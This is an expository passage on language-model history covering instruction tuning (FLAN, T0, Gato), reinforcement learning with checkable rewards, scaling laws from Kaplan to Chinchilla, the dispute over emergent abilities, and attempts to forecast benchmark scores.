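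To test how the number of tasks mattered, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained seven versions of the smaller RoBERTa on growing collections of datasets, starting with ten, and then fine-tuned each version on five tasks. With fewer than about 15 datasets, the extra stage made the model worse on most of the five. Scores rose with each addition after a turning point, which fell between 10 and 25 datasets depending on the task. They concluded that earlier attempts had done poorly because they used too few datasets, typically around a dozen, and not because of a basic flaw in multitask learning. The experiment only partly supports this, because each added dataset also brought more examples. The five test tasks were also in every mixture, so the result is weak evidence about new tasks.

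### FLAN and unseen tasks

In 2018, McCann and colleagues hoped that a network trained on labelled tasks would handle new ones from a description. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on a Google language model with 137 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. They fine-tuned it on tasks phrased as written instructions, a method they named instruction tuning, and called the resulting model FLAN.

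The training mixture came from 62 existing datasets, which the researchers sorted into 12 groups by type of task. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. Up to three reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a judgement of one. To test FLAN on a group of tasks, they trained a version without any datasets from that group. They also left the paraphrasing datasets out of the version tested on inference between sentences, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a very similar task.

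FLAN did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in the prompt. On ten datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with them. These counts use the instruction that did best on development data, so someone who tries only one instruction could expect somewhat worse results.

GPT-3 had stayed near chance on most of a difficult inference test, and Brown and colleagues suspected this was because it read only from left to right. FLAN also reads only from left to right, yet it beat GPT-3 on that test by a large margin, even when GPT-3 was given examples, so reading direction can't be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 did poorly without examples because such prompts look unlike anything in its pretraining text.

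Instruction tuning helped much less on tasks that were already phrased as unfinished sentences. On seven tests of common sense and pronouns, FLAN improved on the original model in only three. The original model had been trained entirely to finish sentences, so an instruction to do so added little.

The researchers also repeated the experiment at five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning substantially improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on tasks they had not seen, but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues guessed that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They trained no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the change could be sudden or gradual.

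Another experiment tested whether the instructions mattered or whether any multitask training would do. One version of the model trained on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and a second trained with the dataset's name in front of each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on unseen tasks. The first version was at a disadvantage because it had to follow instructions for the first time during the evaluation, but the researchers also tested the second with the dataset names it had trained on, and it still did worse than FLAN.

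### T0 and the smaller models

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled tasks. They started from a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters that other researchers had trained further in next-token prediction. The resulting model, T0, was not trained on four kinds of task: inference, working out whom a pronoun refers to, completing sentences, and judging the meaning of a word in context. It equalled or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets for these tasks, with about one sixteenth as many parameters.

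Thirty-six volunteers from 24 institutions had written the prompts, and the organisers encouraged them to be inventive. In one prompt, the writer claims to be an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora and asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge. The comparison with GPT-3 was also stricter than FLAN's. Sanh and colleagues took T0's median score over all the prompts for a dataset, while OpenAI had reported GPT-3's score for a single prompt. When Sanh and colleagues tried ten of their own prompts on GPT-3 for one inference dataset, nine gave results close to guessing. The median score was 53%, below the 63.5% OpenAI had reported.

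A version of T0 with only 3 billion parameters also improved on unseen tasks, whereas Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning made an 8-billion-parameter model worse at them. Sanh and colleagues suggested that the difference might come from T5's pretraining, which consisted mainly of filling gaps in text and often prepares a model better for fine-tuning than predicting the next token does. They suggested that their prompts, which were more varied than FLAN's, may also have helped, but they didn't test the two explanations separately. The size at which instruction tuning starts to help depends on the model and the prompts, so 8 billion parameters is not a general threshold.

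### Why pretraining made the difference

Labelled multitask learning had struggled for a decade, but the same basic recipe now worked, partly because pretraining had already supplied most of the necessary knowledge. FLAN's instruction tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 250 million tokens, while its pretraining dataset contained 2.49 trillion, about 10,000 times as many. Instruction tuning on so little text could hardly teach a network French or the facts needed for a quiz. McCann and colleagues' network had to learn most of its English, along with all ten tasks, from labelled examples, whereas FLAN mainly had to learn which of its abilities an instruction called for.

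The number of tasks mattered too, as the experiments with RoBERTa suggest, and Wei and colleagues found the same for unseen tasks. Average scores rose as they increased the number of task groups in training from one to seven, except when they added sentiment analysis, and did not appear to level off. Radford and colleagues had argued in 2019 that a system learning to handle tasks in general might need hundreds or thousands of datasets. A few dozen were enough for FLAN, probably because text prediction had already exposed it to many kinds of task.

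decaNLP had earlier phrased its tasks as questions in ordinary words. But a pretrained model can already connect a word such as "summarise" with the summaries it has read, whereas a network starting from random weights must learn that connection from the labelled examples.

These reasons are partly inference, because the main experiments with FLAN and T0 all began with a pretrained model. No one trained a network of the same size on the same instructions from random weights. The goal had also changed since T5. Raffel and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each task before testing it, so it could learn from that task's examples whatever the multitask mixture would have taught it. FLAN and T0 were tested on unseen tasks without that fine-tuning, which revealed a benefit of multitask training that fine-tuning would have hidden.

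Labelled tasks and text prediction also overlap. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers, just as a labelled dataset for that task does. They suspect that such pages explain much of what GPT-3 could do without fine-tuning.

### Gato

Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained one transformer, called Gato, on a mixture of 604 tasks in which text was only a small part. Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters and could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm.

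To make this possible, the researchers turned everything into one sequence of tokens. They tokenized text in the usual way, split photographs into small square patches, and represented each button press as a whole number. For a robot, they divided the range of each joint's torque into 1,024 steps. Gato then learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, but only where that token was text or an action, not part of an image.

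Most of the actions in Gato's training data came from specialist agents that had already learned their tasks by reinforcement learning. Nearly every simulated environment had such an agent, and Gato learned to imitate recordings of its better attempts. These recordings made up about 85% of the training mixture, and pure text less than 7%. The data therefore resembled labelled examples, with the specialists supplying the labels, and someone had to train a specialist before Gato could learn a new game.

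On a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist scores 100, Gato scored over 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. They had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time. But the comparison also shows that sharing one network among so many tasks made Gato worse at Atari.

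To study transfer, the researchers left four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned smaller versions of the model, with 364 million parameters, on a few recordings of each task.

| New task | After pretraining on all the data | After pretraining on images and text only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best result | Worse than no pretraining |
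| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than pretraining on similar tasks | Some benefit |
| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

Gato's best evidence of transfer came from a real robot. In its training data, red blocks always went on top of blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded at the new task 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on those demonstrations. However, both tasks involve stacking blocks with the same arm, so this is transfer between closely related tasks.

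GPT-3 was remarkable because it could learn a new task from examples in its prompt. In early trials, demonstrations in the prompt did not significantly improve Gato's performance on new tasks. Reed and colleagues blamed its short context of 1,024 tokens, which sometimes held only a few moments of a game. Another likely reason is that Gato's tasks had less in common than FLAN's. Every FLAN task used English, so what a model learned about a word in one task was useful in others. Learning when to press a button in the video game Boxing is almost no help in learning how to move a robot's elbow.

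*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), a later paper on such agents, states that no work known to its authors had demonstrated generalisation across domains. This seems slightly too strong, since training on images and text helped Gato's smaller version collect apples, but that was only one modest gain. *RoboCat* (2023) used Gato's training procedure only for robot arms, covering 253 tasks. It learned each new task from 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations, then practised it to produce more training data for its successor.

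Negative transfer also occurred in agents that operate computer programs. *SEAgent* (2025) first trained one agent on several programs at once, and that agent did worse than agents that each specialised in one. A single model was then fine-tuned on the specialists' successful attempts before it practised on all the programs together, and this model beat the specialists. As with FLAN, joint training worked better after the model had already learned a good deal.

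### Rewards that a program can check

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, from the same period as FLAN, combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human preferences. In that method, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. For many problems in mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer instead. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, which write out their working at length before they answer.

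The model attempts a problem, and the program compares its final answer with the correct one or runs its code against a set of tests. The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers it for failed ones, so as to maximise

J = average of r over all problems and attempts

People don't have to write out the reasoning, and one checker can grade thousands of problems. They still have to supply the problems with their answers or tests, so this is multitask training with labels that take much less work to produce. The labels also carry little information, since a reward of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, in line with LeCun's low estimate for reinforcement learning. Pretraining matters here because a pretrained model occasionally solves a competition problem,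 while a network starting from random weights would practically never solve one and so would have nothing to learn from.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's training reinforced effective patterns of reasoning that nobody had programmed in. Researchers disagree about whether such patterns are new or whether the base model could already produce them before reinforcement learning.

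### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models before and after reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, then

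chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To see why the number of attempts matters, suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never.

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
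| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Llama and Qwen base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, using six sets of mathematics problems that ranged from school arithmetic to competitions. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, in one case by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one set of problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results.

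A model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved 25 such problems and produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made good solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, and had even narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model widened that range.

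How much this matters depends on what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough attempts, so the number of attempts has to be realistic. They used at most a couple of thousand. But someone who can't check the answers gains little from a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts, and for that person, a model that is right nine times in ten has an ability the other one lacks.

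*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental support for the opposite conclusion. It argues that practice on small steps a model can already manage lets it build long solutions that the base model did not produce. Invented numbers can again show how this could happen. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would give it only a 4% chance of succeeding. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution more than once in three attempts.

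This route depends on the choice of problems. If a model fails a problem every time, all its attempts earn a reward of 0, and training has no basis for favoring the better ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training stays within the base model's limits, and argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take the model beyond them. To compare the two models fairly, it proposes testing whether the trained model solves problems that the base model fails when both get the same large number of attempts.

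Other researchers have examined the solutions themselves to find the source of the improvement. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites studies in which base models already checked their work and went back to correct mistakes, and one that found reasoning models had mainly learned when to do so. In another study it cites, starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain without training. In its own experiments, it intervenes on a base model working on hard competition problems. The paper, subtitled "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", takes a position between the two sides. It finds that reinforcement learning changes little of the text, but changes it at points where the base model would have gone wrong.

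The two sides may also be describing different training. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics models trained mostly on two standard problem sets, in which each problem stood alone and had one final answer. They thought that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of action and feedback might produce new reasoning. Outsiders can check whether it does only when a developer releases versions of a model from both before and after reinforcement learning.

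## From 2020: predictable loss and the dispute over sudden abilities

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, a team at OpenAI published formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These scaling laws gave developers a reason to pay for larger models, but did not predict what those models would be able to do. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people score them.

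### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Their count left out the parameters that store the vocabulary and the word positions, because this gave a cleaner trend. When the models had plenty of data and training time, the loss followed a power law:

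L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, and 1.60 for 175 billion, the size of GPT-3.

Two similar formulas cover the number of training tokens, D, and the computing power, C, in petaflop/s-days:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

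L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Each formula works only when the other factors are not limiting the model's performance. The shape of the network made little difference. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 hardly affected the loss.

The formulas are fits to measurements and must fail at some scale, because no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas would start to contradict each other at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though they warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten.

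They also worked out how to divide additional computing power between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is computing power, so a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Developers took the advice and trained GPT-3, the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher on about 300 billion tokens each.

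### Chinchilla and the division of computing power

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were much too large for the amount of text they had read. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that combines size and data:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

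The first term estimates the loss of an ideal predictor, which nobody can reduce. The second is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can look for the combination of N and D that gives the lowest loss.

To test their formula, the team trained a model called Chinchilla on about the same budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Putting both models into the formula gives these results:

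| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss of an ideal predictor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Added by limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Added by limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from a shortage of text, so making it smaller cost little and the extra tokens gained more. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On the MMLU exam it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher, although the predicted losses differ by only 0.06. (The two training procedures also differed in some minor ways, such as the algorithm for updating the weights.)

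Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how best to divide computing power between model size and training data. With all three, they found that the two should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computing power, a developer should make each about 3.2 times as large.

They gave two reasons for the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues. One concerns the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the weights, which developers usually lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some measurements partway through, when the learning rate was still high and the loss was therefore worse than in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look less effective than they are. As a result, a small budget seemed to favour a smaller model trained for longer, and the best model size appeared to grow faster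 with the budget than it does.

The other reason is that many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the DeepMind models had more than 500 million, and the trend bends slightly as models grow. In a direct comparison, the DeepMind team trained two models with 10²¹ calculations each. The model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size the team recommended, reached a lower loss than the one with 4.74 billion, close to the size the older formula gives.

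Later work added other causes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a 2024 study that blamed the treatment of vocabulary parameters, the time taken to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and the failure to tune settings separately for each model size. In their own experiments on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the method of counting parameters mattered little and tuning mattered most. They could see no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one when they tried 256.

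*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which re-examines the DeepMind formula, reports that other groups also found that model and data should grow at roughly the same rate. One of them found that models trained on better text need fewer tokens per parameter. The exponents therefore depend on the data and the care taken in tuning. However, both sides of this disagreement assumed that a developer can forecast the loss.

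### How a smooth loss can hide a jump

An ability that matters at only one token in 100,000 barely affects the average loss. If mastering it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3.0 to 0.5, the probability of the right token rises from 5% to 61%, but the average loss falls by only 0.000025. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, doubling a model's size lowers a loss of 2.0 by about 0.1, 4,000 times as much. A smooth drop of 0.1 could even come entirely from 4,000 such abilities, each appearing suddenly at a slightly different model size.

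Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this possibility into a theory. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given one or has not. Networks learn the most frequently useful ones first. If the skills are ranked in that order, the frequency of skill number k is

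p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

A network that has learned the first n skills still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others, so its avoidable loss is proportional to their total frequency:

sum of p(k) for all k above n ∝ 1 / n^α

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, a network twice as large learns twice as many skills, and its avoidable loss falls by a factor of 2^α. Avoidable loss therefore follows a power law in the number of parameters, even though each skill appears suddenly.

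The theory worked on data that Michaud and colleagues designed for it. They made 500 small tasks whose frequencies fell as the formula requires. In each task, a network received 100 binary digits and had to decide whether the number of 1s among three particular digits was odd or even. Networks below a certain size failed at a given task and larger ones succeeded, but the average loss over all 500 tasks fell smoothly as networks grew.

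The evidence from real language models was weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, an open series trained on the same text at different sizes, on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills. Gradual learning would produce the same pattern, and they concede that it might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

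In another test, they grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change the weights of the smallest Pythia model. One group consisted of tokens that continue a numbered sequence, which looks like a single skill. The theory predicted that plotting group size against rank, both on logarithmic scales, would give a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with many others.

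Later studies found both support for the theory and problems with it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

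### Smooth loss without hidden jumps

A 2025 study from MIT offers a different reason for the smooth loss. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore started from the fact that a language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and even more concepts, in a space of a few thousand dimensions. (Ziming Liu was also one of Michaud's co-authors.)

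A network could deal with the shortage by representing common concepts clearly and dropping rare ones. Its errors would then come from the missing concepts, much as in Michaud and colleagues' theory, and the loss would follow a power law only if the concepts' frequencies did. The network could instead represent all the concepts in slightly overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Its errors would then come from interference between concepts. In the MIT team's simplified network, this interference was inversely proportional to the network's width, almost regardless of how often each concept occurred.

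The team checked the output layers of four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a representation, the representations overlapped, and the overlaps shrank with width as predicted. The loss fell in proportion to width to the power of −0.91, close to the −1 in the theory.

This also agrees with the DeepMind formula. A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its number of layers times the square of its width. If depth and width grow together, doubling the width multiplies the parameter count by eight and halves the error. That corresponds to an exponent of one third, close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured.

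If the MIT account is right, the loss can fall smoothly without being the sum of thousands of small jumps. But that account concerns how clearly a network represents tokens and concepts, while carrying a 1 in addition is a calculation. Models could represent every number a little more clearly as they get larger and still add correctly only above a certain size. The MIT account and the small-jumps account may therefore describe different parts of what a larger model gains.

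### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the sudden changes their usual name and definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones do not. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

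Wei and colleagues give the example of a test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion. The same ability can appear at quite different model sizes. They point out that better training data may lower the threshold.

Another example is the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 had done no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that this might be because GPT-3 reads only from left to right. Google's PaLM also reads from left to right, but it scored clearly above chance when Google increased it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's failure with 175 billion parameters was a poor guide to how a larger model of the same general design could do on this test.

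Ganguli and colleagues had described the contrast between predictable loss and surprising abilities a few months earlier. Besides arithmetic and exam questions, they pointed to Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved the given problem rose very little as the models grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters roughly doubled, from 68 billion to 138 billion.

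They were mainly concerned with how this combination affects developers' decisions. A formula for the loss makes a large investment less risky, so a company can have a sound financial case for building a model even though it can't list what the model will do and some of the surprises may be harmful.

### Schaeffer's objection

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the apparent jumps result from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

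| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 82% |

An ability seems to appear suddenly when researchers count only fully correct answers, because a model gets no credit for answers that are partly right. Counting correct tokens reveals that earlier partial success and the improvement that follows. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers scored addition by how much of the digit sequence a model got right, the improvement was gradual. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

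GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show how much this explains. If each sum is treated as three digits that the model gets right independently and with equal probability, the models below 6 billion parameters, which solved fewer than 1% of the problems, would get at most 22% of single digits right. The 13-billion-parameter model, which solved 8% of the problems, would get 43% of the digits right, and the full GPT-3, which solved 80%, would get 93%. The rise from 43% to 93% is still steep, but it looks far less like an ability appearing from nothing. Someone who had checked single digits in the smaller models might have predicted it.

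Wei and colleagues had raised the problem themselves a year earlier. On six tasks that they classed as emergent, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict the size at which the scores would start to rise. They also thought the scoring did not fully explain emergence, because abilities emerged on multiple-choice tests too, where a model picks one option and there is no long chain of tokens in which small errors multiply.

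Multiple-choice scoring can still exaggerate a change, because each question is marked either right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.24, two wrong options 0.24 each and the third wrong option 0.28. It picks that third wrong option and scores 0. If a larger model gives the right option 0.28 and the others 0.24 each, it scores 1, though the probabilities have barely changed. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used, avoids this by adding up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. In this example, the Brier score improves only from 0.77 to 0.69, where 0 is perfect.

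### Thresholds that remain

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They took models saved at intermediate points in training and scored them on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They measured the share of correct answers, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, so the turning point remained even with smoother scoring.

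The score may climb gradually after a turning point rather than jump. The flat part before it is the bigger problem for forecasters, because it contains no trend to extend. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, a task would show this pattern if it depended on one skill, or on several that networks learn when they reach about the same size.

Du and colleagues propose to define emergence by loss instead of size. An ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower one have it. Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 1.95. By the DeepMind formula, Gopher would lack it and Chinchilla would have it, although Chinchilla is the smaller model, and a developer could calculate which future models would cross the threshold. But the developer can only learn the threshold from a model that has already crossed it, so they can't use this definition to predict when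 an ability that no model has yet shown will appear.

Other studies suggest that different scoring removes only some of the irregularity. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found a smooth and predictable trend in only 39% of the tasks they examined. They also cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent".

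Chance differences between training runs could also produce sharp changes. A network starts from random weights, so two networks of the same size may end up with different skills. Suppose a run scores 95% if it learns a task and 5% if it fails. Suppose also that the share of runs that learn the task rises from one in ten at the smallest size to three in ten at the next and eight in ten at the largest. With many runs at each size, the average score would rise from 14% to 32% to 77%. But a developer who trains only one network of each size might well see 5%, 5% and 95%.

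The jump in that series would be real, since the last model can do the task and the other two can't. But its position would depend partly on luck, and in a second series it might come one size earlier. Developers can rarely check this because they can usually afford to train their largest models only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues note.

Whether the jumps are real therefore depends on the task. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection explains much of the effect for long answers scored as all or nothing, such as sums, but it doesn't explain the turning points that Du and colleagues found on exams. The choice of measure also depends on its purpose. A researcher looking for early signs of arithmetic should count correct digits, but a shop preparing bills needs the whole total to be right. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability that improves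 gradually on a finer measure should still count as emergent.

### Naming an ability in advance

Even if every ability improved gradually on some measure, a forecaster would still have to know which ability to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues' method starts with a task and a set of right answers, so it can turn a surprising graph of addition scores into a smooth one only after someone has thought to test addition.

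Chain-of-thought prompting is a clearer case. The user gives examples that include intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. Wei and colleagues report that this beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Before anyone tried the technique, there were no scores that could show a trend, smooth or sudden. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that nobody knows the full range of tasks that existing language models can perform from a prompt.

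Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. As with Huang and colleagues' later theory about rare tasks, forecasters would first have to name the ability and then find it in trillions of tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues foresaw the general problem but named no specific ability. In their January 2020 paper, they wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared this to economic growth, which doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests written by many contributors, included dozens on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called these tasks prime candidates for future emergence. This gave forecasters a list of abilities to watch,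 but not the model sizes or dates at which they might appear.

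## From 2021: attempts to forecast abilities, and how they turned out

Forecasters can avoid part of the problem of naming an ability by predicting scores on an existing benchmark. Its questions and scoring rules are public before the next model exists, so nobody can choose them afterwards to suit the result. From 2021, some researchers asked people to forecast these scores, and others tried to calculate them from smaller models.

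### Forecasting contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organised a contest to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. One was MATH, a set of American high-school mathematics competition problems, on which the best published score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% after a year and about 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure surprisingly high. In the last days of June 2022, Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, which scored 50.3% on MATH. On the MMLU exam, the forecasters expected 57.1%, but Chinchilla reached 67.5%.

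The MATH forecast would have been too high if the contest had ended a month earlier, because the best published score before Minerva was still 6.9%. The forecasters were too optimistic about image classifiers that resist small alterations designed to fool them. They expected the best system to get about 70% right, and it got 66.6%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. That year the institute checked the forecasts for four of its AI questions. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them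 24.6%. Both groups had overestimated progress in making cheap hydrogen and removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes two predictions based on much smaller models trained in the same way. One was of GPT-4's final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models, which used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the formula closely predicted GPT-4's loss.

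The other prediction concerned an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass. OpenAI measured how often each small model's attempts passed and fitted the formula

−average of log(pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are constants. The logarithm turns a curve that looks abrupt into one that a forecaster can extend. Suppose that k is 0.2, all the problems are equally hard, and a model with one thousandth of the final model's computing power passes 10% of the time.

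| Share of the final computing power | −log(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 1/10,000 | 3.6 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 56% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power divides the middle column by about 1.6, so the first three rows are enough to predict the fourth.

OpenAI sorted most of the problems into groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions of GPT-4's pass rates before the model finished training. Using models with at most one thousandth of the computing power, it predicted the results for most groups well, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve. It can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller ones fail.

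The technical report also describes a task, called hindsight neglect, for which the earlier trend would have led to a wrong prediction. The task requires a model to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of whether it paid off. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

### From loss to a test score

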